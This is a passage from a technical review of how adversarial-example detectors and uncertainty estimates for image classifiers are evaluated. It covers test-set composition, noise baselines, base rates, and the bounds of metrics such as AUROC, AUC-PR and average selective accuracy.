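With a 7-by-7 square on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, detection accuracy ranged from 96% for an attack that changes a few pixels strongly to 62.5% for the basic iterative method, where guessing would give 50%. The precision and recall for the basic iterative method imply that the detector flagged 81% of attacked images but also 56% of clean ones. These figures are favourable because Li, Xu and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result, whereas a real operator doesn't know which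 attack is coming. Detection was also worse with a less accurate classifier. When the network was 80.8% accurate instead of 96%, detection accuracy ranged from 52% to 78% across the attacks.

They did not test an adaptive attack. An obvious one would optimise the perturbation over many positions of the square at once, so that the network still gives the wrong answer under occlusion. They compare their 76% accuracy in detecting PGD images with the roughly 47% of PGD images that an adversarially trained network still classifies correctly, and conclude that detection is the better defence. The two numbers measure different things, because the first also counts clean images that were correctly accepted, and a detected image still has no correct label.

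*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, which tests whether a batch of incoming images, rather than a single image, follows the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. The test combines two measurements taken from the values in the classifier's last hidden layer.

The first is how widely the images in the batch spread out. With a similarity measure $\ell$ that equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, the spread is

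$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), f(x'))\big]$$

where $f$ gives the hidden values and $x$ and $x'$ are two different images from the same set. The method squares the difference between the spread of the batch and that of the reference set. The second measurement adds small random noise to each image many times and records how the hidden values vary in response, on the theory that attacked images sit close to a class boundary and react less stably. To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets, reshuffles them at random many times and recalculates the combined statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5% when the batch really does come from the same source as the reference images.

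Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that raises the classification loss, as PGD does, while also lowering the statistic that the detector uses. The table shows how often each version of the test raised an alarm on CIFAR-10 batches made up entirely of attacked images, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$.

| Statistic | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
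| Spread only | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise only | PGD | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| Response to noise only | Adaptive | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both combined | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both combined | Adaptive | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread appeared to detect adversarial examples perfectly until someone attacked it, after which it was the weaker of the two detectors. Combining the two worked much better and gave the strongest result against an adaptive attack among these detectors. However, the test's own designers built the attack, and others may find a better one.

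Part of the test's strength also comes from using batches. Each adapted image may show only slight signs of the attack, but the test combines them across the batch. An attacker can counter this by sending fewer attacked images. When 80% of a batch of 50 was clean, the combined test detected ordinary PGD images in only 35% of batches. An alarm also doesn't identify which images were attacked, and it may not indicate an attack at all, since the test responds to any change in the distribution that affects its two measurements, including harmless changes.

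## How test sets are mixed and what the baselines are for

A detection score depends on the test set as well as the uncertainty estimate. Researchers decide which inputs the detector should flag, which it should accept, and how many of each to include. Their designs differ most in how they treat images that contain random noise.

Feinman and colleagues used both clean and noisy images as negatives, the inputs that a detector should let through. For each attack, they made as many noisy images as attacked ones, with perturbations of similar size. Smith and Gal also used both kinds as negatives. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared clean, noisy and attacked digits, and took it as encouraging that uncertainty was similar on the noisy and attacked ones. Feng and colleagues used a main test set of half clean and half attacked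 inputs, with no noisy ones. For comparison, they made two more runs, one on clean inputs alone and one on an even mix of clean inputs and inputs with Gaussian noise.

These designs can lead to opposite verdicts on the same estimate. When the negatives are a mixture, the AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC against each part:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{clean}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{noisy}}$$

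Here $w$ is the share of clean images among the negatives. Suppose $w$ is 0.5, every attacked image has higher uncertainty than every clean one, and attacked and noisy images have the same distribution of uncertainty. Then $A_{\text{clean}}$ is 1, $A_{\text{noisy}}$ is 0.5, and the total is 0.75. Rawat and colleagues would count this as a success, but 0.75 is a mediocre score in the other design.

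An uncertainty estimate also scores an AUROC of 0.75 if it can't separate attacked images from clean ones at all but gives every noisy image lower uncertainty than every attacked one. Something close to this inflated Smith and Gal's results, because a clipping error gave their noisy images very low epistemic uncertainty. A single AUROC against a mix of clean and noisy images can't distinguish the two cases, so it is better to report one AUROC against the clean images and another against the noisy ones.

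Counting noisy images as negatives is also debatable. Rejecting a noisy image is a false alarm only if the network would have classified it correctly. Noise lowered the accuracy of Feinman and colleagues' networks from 98.7% to 97.2% on MNIST, from 82.6% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 92.2% to 79.2% on the house numbers of SVHN. The SVHN network therefore misclassified about a fifth of its noisy images. A sound uncertainty estimate should be high for those images, but the test counts rejecting them as a false alarm.

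### When noise and attacks produce similar uncertainty

Rawat and colleagues trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including a dropout network. They measured mutual information, predictive entropy and the share of forward passes that disagree with the most common label. All three rose with the budget of an FGSM attack on the averaged prediction and with the strength of Gaussian noise, although for most of the networks accuracy fell more slowly under noise than under attack.

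They then plotted each image's mutual information against the probability of its predicted class. The plot for attacked digits with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ looked much like the plot for digits with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They concluded that Bayesian networks treat adversarial images as inputs far from the training data, so uncertainty could be used to detect attacks.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so the networks may simply have been uncertain about badly damaged images. The attacked images in the plots also came from a one-step attack on a separate, ordinary network, rather than from a search for perturbations that would leave the Bayesian networks confident.

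The networks weren't reliably more uncertain about inputs further from the training data either. Rawat and colleagues also tested images of pure static. One of the four networks was highly confident on static whose pixels had the same mean and spread as MNIST's, although its uncertainty had risen sharply for slightly perturbed digits.

Even if the similarity holds, a detector that gives noise and attacks the same score can't distinguish an attack from noise caused by a bad camera.

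### What each run isolates

Feng and colleagues scored all their runs by average selective accuracy. This is the accuracy on the inputs left after rejecting the most uncertain ones, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. The table gives their two baselines for three of the networks, along with plain accuracy on clean inputs. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy, nothing rejected | Clean-only run | Half clean, half noisy |
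|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.26% | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.33% | 98.99% | 98.76% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 99.37% | 99.35% |

The clean-only run measures how well uncertainty ranks a network's ordinary errors. On CIFAR-10, rejecting inputs at random would leave the dropout network's accuracy at about 94.1%. If every error had higher uncertainty than every correct prediction, the average accuracy would be about 99.8%. The actual score of 99.37% is close to that, so the uncertainty estimate identified most of the ordinary errors. The run is less informative on MNIST, where the network is right more than 99% of the time and even random rejection scores above 99%.

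The noisy run tests whether random change of roughly the same size as the attack disturbs the model. Noisy images keep their true labels, so accepting them does no harm as long as the network still classifies them correctly. The scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 99.98% to 98.84%, was on MNIST for a network trained by function-space variational inference, which approximates a distribution over the functions a network can compute rather than over its weights.

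Only the adversarial mix tests perturbations chosen to cause harm. Selective accuracy fell sharply under PGD but hardly changed under noise, so the size of the perturbation can't explain the drop. But the gap between the clean-only and adversarial scores exaggerates how badly the uncertainty estimate fails. Under a successful attack, the model misclassifies about half the inputs before any are rejected, so even a perfect detector would score lower than on clean inputs.

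The noisy run is useful because noise isn't always harmless. Feng and colleagues also measured the average negative log-likelihood of the accepted inputs, a loss that is large when the model is confident and wrong. For a dropout ResNet-18 on MNIST, this loss was 0.00 on clean inputs, 1.60 on the mix with FGSM images and 2.34 on the mix with noisy ones. Random noise raised the loss more than FGSM did, and without the noise baseline, one might have credited the FGSM result to the attack's choice of direction. On a smaller, four-layer network, the loss stayed at 0.00 with the same noise.

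None of these runs puts noisy and attacked images in the same test set, so they don't show whether uncertainty separates the two. Feinman and colleagues compared them directly on MNIST. FGSM images had higher dropout variance than their clean originals in 92.2% of cases, but higher than their noisy counterparts in only 79.5%. For the version of the basic iterative method that continues past the first error, the figures were 60.7% and 35.6%. In most cases, then, random noise of the same length raised uncertainty more than this attack did. Comparing attacked images only with clean ones would have suggested a weak but real signal of attack.

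### Matching the size of the noise

A noise baseline is a fair comparison only if the noise is about as large as the attack, and there are several ways to measure size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Feng and colleagues attacked these images with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and gave the Gaussian noise a standard deviation equal to $\varepsilon$. An attack that uses its full budget on every value has the Euclidean length

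$$\|\eta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0314 \times 55.4 \approx 1.74$$

The Gaussian noise has almost the same Euclidean length as the attack, because each of its values has an expected square of $\varepsilon^2$ and the sum of these squares over thousands of values varies little. But the attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, which is one standard deviation of the noise, so about 32% of the noise values exceed the limit. The largest of the 3,072 is typically around 3.7 times $\varepsilon$, or about 30 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's maximum of 8.

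Other kinds of noise involve different trade-offs. The lengths below come from the same formula, before any correction to keep pixel values in the legal range.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | Euclidean length | Values outside ±ε |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget on every value | 1.74 | none |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε | 1.74 | 32% |
| The same Gaussian noise, cut off at ±ε | 1.25 | none |
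| Uniform between −ε and ε | 1.00 | none |
| +ε or −ε at random | 1.74 | none |

The random signs in the last row match a full-budget attack in both respects and differ from FGSM only in which values go up and which down. They would be the cleanest control for an attack like FGSM, but none of the four studies used them.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the design. Feng and colleagues used noise that exceeds the budget at many pixels. Where this noise still did no harm, it gives stronger evidence against size as an explanation than weaker noise would have. When noisy images serve as negatives, however, the strength of the noise directly affects the score. Weak noise leaves the negatives close to clean images, while strong noise raises their uncertainty and makes them harder to separate from the attacked images.

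Attacks also don't always use their whole budget. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes detecting attacks by comparing the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours, and it reports the measured size of each attack. On CIFAR-10, the total change made by one-step FGSM, measured as L2 length, was nearly the maximum possible given its largest change to any pixel value, while the basic iterative method reached only about five-sixths of its own maximum.

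Feinman and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the noise to the average length of the changes each attack made. On CIFAR-10, this average was 0.48 for the version of the basic iterative method that stops at the first error and 2.14 for the version that continues. For attacks that change a few pixels strongly, they created the noise by setting the same number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum. Rawat and colleagues instead compared how far noisy and attacked digits lay from the nearest training image.

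Clipping can make noise and an attack differ in length (L2 norm) even when they were carefully matched. Software normally resets pixel values outside the legal range to the nearest limit. On a black background, this removes the negative half of Gaussian noise and shortens the noise there by about 29%. Clipping shortens attacks too. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests on MNIST, where most of each image is black, FGSM changed pixels by up to 0.302 but altered only 56% of them. The average length was 5.9, whereas changing all 784 pixels by 0.302 would give a length of about 8.5. Unclipped noise with a length of 8.5 would therefore have been over 40% longer than the attack.

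### Failed attacks and ordinary errors

Some attacked images don't fool the network, and researchers have to decide whether to count them as adversarial examples. Counting them makes sense if the aim is to detect tampering, since the images were still altered, but not if the aim is to prevent errors, since rejecting them would discard correct answers.

Detectors can behave very differently on the two kinds. *Feature Squeezing* reports them separately:

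| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

*Feature Squeezing* leaves failed attacks out of its AUROC values because the right output for them is unclear. On MNIST, the attacks succeeded about 86% of the time on average, so counting all of them would lower the share flagged from 98% to roughly 87%. Dropping failures raises the score for this detector, but it lowered the AUROC of mutual information to chance in Smith and Gal's test of the fast gradient attack. A failed attack may leave an image close to a class boundary, where forward passes disagree more than they do after a clear success.

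Selective accuracy makes this choice unnecessary because it scores each accepted prediction by whether it is correct. If an attack fails and the model accepts the input, the prediction counts as correct, whereas a detection test would count it as a miss.

A network tends to have high uncertainty on clean images that it misclassifies, so these images cause false alarms in a detection test, and removing them inflates the detector's score. Alshemali, Graham and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Robust Image Classification*, tested a detector that rejects images with high dropout uncertainty, accepts those with low uncertainty, and decides borderline cases by whether cropped copies receive the same label. They removed misclassified clean images before scoring, but this changed little because their MNIST network was 98% accurate.

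The effect could be larger where the network makes more mistakes. Feinman and colleagues attacked only images the network classified correctly, reasoning that an attacker has no motive to perturb one that is already misclassified. That is sensible, but it left about one in six CIFAR-10 images unattacked, presumably including many of the hardest.

### Mixtures with unfamiliar images

Tests on out-of-distribution images also commonly use an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and the designer must choose which half to attack. Feng and colleagues perturbed only the unfamiliar images, to make the network confident about them. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) includes attacks that raise the entropy of ordinary MNIST digits, and a balanced test on MNIST and notMNIST, a set of printed letters. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses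 attacks in both directions, raising the entropy of MNIST digits while causing errors, and lowering the entropy of FashionMNIST images so that they avoid detection.

The test in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* then discards the most uncertain half of the inputs and measures accuracy on the rest. This cut-off suits an even mix of digits and unfamiliar images, because a perfect ranking would remove exactly the unfamiliar ones. A real operator wouldn't know the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in advance. If it were only 10%, discarding half of all inputs would discard at least 44% of the familiar ones.

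### How common attacks are

Most of these test sets are half attacked, but a real system may meet attacks far less often. The share of attacked inputs, called the base rate, determines how much an alarm means. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of attacked inputs that the detector catches and $\text{FPR}$ the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

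$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1 - \pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Take a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and give it 10,000 inputs.

| Attacked share | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

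The detector is the same in every row, and so is its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks. For 90% of its alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are attacks, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% of clean inputs to about 0.1% while it still caught 90% of attacks.

Alshemali and colleagues report a detector that flagged 4,796 of 4,930 FGSM-attacked images and 252 of 4,977 clean ones, so 95% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of the images were attacked, the same error rates would make about 16% of its alarms correct.

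Security researchers have long known about this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting intruders on a computer network requires a very low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning systems for this task still wrongly flagged around one harmless event in a hundred. *Feature Squeezing* also acknowledges that most real inputs are benign, and sets its threshold to flag at most 5% of legitimate training images instead of maximising accuracy on a balanced set. This helps, but the table shows that 5% is still far too high when attacks are rare.

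In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in the recorded actions of AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

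The kind of negatives mattered about as much as the base rate. This detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are harder to tell from attacks. With the base rate fixed at 2%, precision fell from 0.117 with only ordinary negatives to 0.039 with only hard ones. Similarly, if noisy images cause more false alarms than clean ones, an image detector's precision depends on how many noisy images the system receives, and an estimate from clean images alone will be too high.

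A paper can avoid choosing a ratio by reporting each group separately. *AEGIS* reports calibration and entropy for clean images and for each type of attack, with an average entropy of 0.23 on clean images. But averages don't show how much the groups overlap, so they can't be converted into a false alarm rate. Catch rates and false alarm rates at a stated threshold are more useful, because readers can put them into the formula with their own base rate.

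An even mix is still a reasonable way to test whether uncertainty ranks attacked inputs above clean ones. With 1% attacked inputs, a test set of 10,000 would contain only 100 attacks, and overall accuracy would stay high even if the network misclassified and accepted all of them. An attacker also decides how many attacked inputs to send, so the base rate isn't fixed.

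## How detection is scored and what the best and worst scores are

Suppose a test set has four clean images and four attacked ones, and the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. Two uncertainty estimates, X and Y, rank the eight images as follows, where A is an attacked image and C is a clean one.

| Estimate | From most uncertain to least uncertain |
|---|---|
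| X | A A C A C A C C |
| Y | A A A C C C A C |

Y puts three attacked images at the top of the list but gives the fourth very low uncertainty. X's mistakes are more spread out. Which is better depends on the metric.

### Metrics for telling two groups apart

An ROC curve plots the share of attacked images flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of clean images flagged (the false positive rate) as the operator lowers the uncertainty threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the share of attacked–clean pairs in which the attacked image has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting as half. X and Y each order 13 of the 16 pairs here correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0.5 and a completely reversed one 0.

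Researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one. In the example, the two definitions agree because the network misclassifies every attacked image and no clean ones. They no longer match if an attack fails or the network misclassifies a clean image.

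The AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (another name for the true positive rate). A common way to estimate it is to go down the list, note the precision at each attacked image, and average these values. For X, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. For Y, they are 1, 1, 1 and 4/7, which average 0.89.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives measures detection at a single threshold. The operator sets the threshold to flag 95% of the attacked images, and the metric is the share of clean images that are also flagged. With only four attacked images, the threshold must flag all four. At that threshold, X also flags two of the four clean images and Y flags three, so they score 50% and 75%. Lower is better, and a random ranking scores about 95%. Many OOD papers treat the ordinary inputs as the positives,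 so their metric is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the model accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones.

### Metrics for the predictions that remain

Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the inputs that remain after rejection, measures what a user gets.

| Images rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 57% | 67% | 60% | 75% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
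| Y | 50% | 57% | 67% | 80% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 100% |

Average selective accuracy (ASA) is the mean of each row, 71.9% for X and 68.2% for Y. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the same quantity AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, and *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, calls it AURAC. Other papers plot the error rate (risk) against the accepted share (coverage). The area under that curve, AURC, is one minus the ASA.

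Unlike these metrics, the average negative log-likelihood (ANLL) depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers, even when the order stays the same. It is the mean of $-\log p$ over the accepted inputs, averaged again over the rejection rates, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. If the true class has a probability of 0.9 on every clean image and 0.01 on every attacked one, the losses are 0.11 and 4.61, and the ANLL is 1.37 for X and 1.54 for Y. A stronger attack that lowers 0.01 to 0.001 raises X's ANLL to 2.01 and leaves the other metrics unchanged.

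The ANLL also penalises correct predictions made with less than full confidence. On clean MNIST digits, Feng and colleagues measured an ANLL of 0.20 for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network and 0.00 for a dropout network, though both had an ASA of at least 99.98%. A loss of 0.20 corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the true class. The best possible ANLL is zero, and there is no worst value because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

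| Metric | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | equal |
| AUC-PR | 0.85 | 0.89 | Y |
| False positive rate at 95% true positives | 50% | 75% | X |
| ASA | 71.9% | 68.2% | X |
| ANLL | 1.37 | 1.54 | X |

Y has the higher AUC-PR because the top of its list contains only attacked images. An operator with time to inspect three images should choose Y. An operator who acts automatically on the most confident predictions should choose X, because one of Y's two most confident predictions is for an attacked image. Feng and colleagues call AUROC and ASA incomparable, and the example supports this, since two estimates with the same AUROC differ by almost four points in ASA.

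### The ceiling and floor of ASA

Take a large test set, half clean and half attacked, in which the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. A perfect detector rejects only attacked images until none are left. After it has rejected a share $r$ of all images, the correct ones still make up half of the original set, and the accepted ones make up $1 - r$ of it. The selective accuracy is therefore

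$$\frac{0.5}{1 - r} \quad \text{for } r \le 0.5,$$

and 100% from then on. Averaging over all rejection rates gives

$$\text{ASA}_{\max} = \int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5 \ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 84.7\%$$

A perfectly reversed detector rejects all the clean images first. Its accuracy is $(0.5 - r)/(1 - r)$ until half the images are gone and zero afterwards, which gives

$$\text{ASA}_{\min} = 0.5 - 0.5 \ln 2 \approx 15.3\%$$

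A random detector keeps the accuracy at 50% throughout, so its ASA is 50%.

The limits that Feng and colleagues give, 87.5% and 12.5%, are incorrect. They would be correct if the perfect detector's accuracy rose linearly from 50% to 100%, as the paper describes, but the accuracy curve lies below that straight line. When the perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the images, the accuracy is 0.5/0.75, or 66.7%, rather than 75%.

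The paper's results fit the corrected limits. It averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99% in one-point steps, which moves the limits slightly, to 84.4% and 15.6%, and mistakes on the clean images lower both a little further. In its OOD tests, where every unfamiliar image counts as an error, the highest ASA was about 84.2%, and the CIFAR-10 networks scored between 15.2% and 15.3% when PGD perturbed the unfamiliar images. The correction strengthens the paper's case because it shows that 15.3% is about as low as a score can go, whereas a floor of 12.5% would suggest that the estimate still ranked a few inputs properly.

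### Confident errors weigh most

A wrong prediction lowers the selective accuracy at every rejection rate at which the model still accepts it, and it matters more when few other inputs remain. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out how much each error counts. If $G$ is the share of inputs about which the model is no more confident than it is about this one, the error has the weight

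$$\alpha = -\ln(1 - G)$$

and one minus the ASA is the average of these weights over all inputs, with correct predictions counting as zero. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of 0.11, one at the median 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6.

When a finite set of $n$ inputs is ranked from least to most confident, an error at position $i$ has weight $\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-i+1}$. In the example, X's four errors have weights of 0.13, 0.27, 0.63 and 1.22. Their sum, 2.25, divided by the eight inputs is 0.281, which is one minus X's ASA. Y's most confident error alone has a weight of 1.72.

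*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) regards this weighting as excessive and proposes another average. Instead of the error rate among accepted inputs, it uses the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. Averaged over coverage, this is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\, a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before any rejection and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Lower is better. X and Y both score 0.17, because the formula depends only on accuracy and AUROC. For an even mix with every attack successful, the limits are 0.125 and 0.375.

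Whether the heavier weighting is a flaw depends on how the score is used. It makes sense in a test of robustness, because confident errors are what an attacker wants and no threshold will reject them. But it also means that a small number of very confident predictions can decide the score. At a rejection rate of 99%, only 100 images remain from a test set of 10,000.

### The lowest possible AUC-PR

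A completely reversed ranking has an AUROC of zero, but its AUC-PR is always above zero because the number of negatives limits how many false alarms there can be, and so how low precision can fall. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) illustrate this in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* with a set of 100 positives and 200 negatives. A precision of 0.2 at a recall of 0.6 would require 60 true alarms and 240 false ones, but the set has only 200 negatives.

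To find the floor, let $\pi$ be the share of positives and suppose the detector flags every negative before any positive. Once it has also flagged a share $t$ of the positives, the precision is $\pi t / (1 - \pi + \pi t)$. The area under this curve is

$$\text{AUC-PR}_{\min} = \int_0^1 \frac{\pi t}{1 - \pi + \pi t}\,dt = 1 - \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \ln \frac{1}{1 - \pi}$$

A random ranking has an AUC-PR of $\pi$, so both reference points move with the mix.

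| Share of positives | Reversed ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 27.8% | 15.4% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 30.7% | 50% |
| 72.2% | 50.8% | 72.2% |

A reader who doesn't know these floors could mistake some published results for weak detection. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether four Dirichlet-based models could tell attacked images from clean ones. Under the largest PGD label attack on CIFAR-10, two of the models scored 31.2% and 31.4%. These scores are almost exactly the floor for an even mix of attacked and clean images, so nearly every attacked image had lower uncertainty than nearly every clean one.

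Readers can also use the floor to tell which group was counted as positive. The lowest AUC-PR that Kopetzki and colleagues report for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN images is 15.4%. They describe the OOD images, here SVHN, as the positives. But the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so no ranking could score below 50.8% with SVHN as the positives. The floor with CIFAR-10 as the positives is 15.4%, the same as the reported score.

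A change in the share of positives causes more trouble when the attack itself produces it. Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether low uncertainty identifies correct predictions, which are the positives here. One model's AUC-PR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% without an attack to 0.3% under the strongest one. The lowest possible AUC-PR is about half of $\pi$ when $\pi$ is small, so correct predictions must have made up less than 1% of the attacked images, and a random ranking would also have scored below 1%. Most of the fall therefore comes from the loss of accuracy, and we cannot tell from the AUC-PR how much worse the uncertainty estimates became.

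To make scores comparable between datasets, Boyd and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range between the lowest and highest possible scores, so the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1 on every dataset. They decided against setting zero at the random score, partly because a ranking worse than chance would then get a negative value, which they found counter-intuitive for an area. In detection tests, a negative value would be useful because it would show that uncertainty tends to be lower on the out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs than on normal ones.

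### Weak attacks raise ASA

The limits of 15.3% and 84.7% assume that every attack succeeds. If some fail, the network is right more often before it rejects anything, and the whole scale moves up. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derived the best possible risk–coverage area for any error rate. In terms of the accuracy $a$ before rejection, their result and its mirror image are

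$$\text{ASA}_{\max} = a - a \ln a, \qquad \text{ASA}_{\min} = a + (1 - a)\ln(1 - a)$$

| Accuracy before rejection | Worst ASA | Random ASA | Best ASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.3% | 50% | 84.7% |
| 70% | 33.9% | 70% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 67.0% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 94.4% | 99% | almost 100% |

A high ASA can therefore mean that the uncertainty estimate distinguished the attacked images or that the attack did little damage. Two MNIST networks from Feng and colleagues show how this can reverse a comparison. Under one-step FGSM, the network trained by function-space variational inference had an ASA of 88.5%, above even the uncorrected ceiling, and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had 86.7%. The higher score doesn't show that the first network has the better uncertainty estimate, because the two scores are on different scales: the first network still classified 41.9% of the attacked digits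 correctly, compared with 21.4% for the second.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes a ratio that removes most of this effect. In terms of ASA, it is

$$\frac{\text{ASA} - \text{ASA}_{\text{random}}}{\text{ASA}_{\max} - \text{ASA}_{\text{random}}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for anything worse.

| Network under FGSM | Accuracy on the mix | Best ASA | Actual ASA | Ratio |
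|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-space variational inference | 70.6% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 0.73 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.4% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 0.86 |

On this measure, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network ranks its errors better. Its ASA is lower because it makes more errors. The simplest precaution is to report accuracy without rejection next to the ASA, as *Walking Through Uncertainty* does for each of its benchmarks.

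### Scores below chance

An AUROC near 0.5 usually means that a score is uninformative, while one near 0 means that it separates the two classes but ranks them in reverse. Smith and Gal, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.07 for the entropy of a dropout network.

Reversing the rule to flag inputs with low entropy would give a good detector, but the uncertainty estimate would still be bad. Detection only requires the score to differ between the two groups of inputs. For the estimate to be trustworthy, higher values must also go with more errors, because a user will act on the confident predictions and check the others. With an AUROC of 0.07 and attacks that mostly succeed, rejecting the most uncertain inputs tends to remove correct predictions and keep wrong ones, so the user would do better to ignore the estimate.

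Reversing the rule doesn't repair the estimate. On ordinary inputs, uncertain predictions are more likely to be wrong, so a reversed rule would reject the network's most reliable predictions and accept its doubtful ones. The reversed rule also works only against attacks that lower uncertainty. An attacker who knows the rule can stop the attack earlier, when entropy is about the same as for a clean image.

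An informative score can have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. For example, if an estimate orders the eight images as A A C C C C A A, it gets 8 of the 16 pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.5. Yet a rule that flags both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty would separate the groups perfectly. The estimate's ASA is only 39.6%, well below chance, because the two attacked images at the confident end carry the heaviest weights. Histograms of uncertainty for the two groups would show this pattern, which can't be seen from the AUROC alone.

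### The gap to perfect ordering

Knowing the ceiling makes it possible to ask how far short of it a model falls, and why. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the two curves at each coverage $c$, the share of inputs the model accepts. With perfect ordering, selective accuracy is 1 as long as $c \le a$, and $a/c$ after that. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this and the real curve:

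$$\Delta(c) = \overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) - \text{acc}_c$$

In the example, X has a selective accuracy of 75% when it accepts half of the images, which is 25 points below the 100% that perfect ordering would give. The average of this gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues had introduced earlier. They measured it on a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network had an error rate of 29% on all the images and about 6% on the half it was most confident about. With perfect ordering, it could have accepted 71% of the images without any errors.

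Even the best possible uncertainty estimate can have an ASA well below the perfect-ordering ceiling. Suppose a set of pictures is so ambiguous that a coin toss decides each label. Any model is right half the time, and the correct uncertainty is the same for every picture, so the best possible estimate can only reject pictures at random, which gives an ASA of 50%. The ceiling is still 84.7%, almost 35 points higher, because it assumes knowledge of which predictions happened to match the coin tosses.

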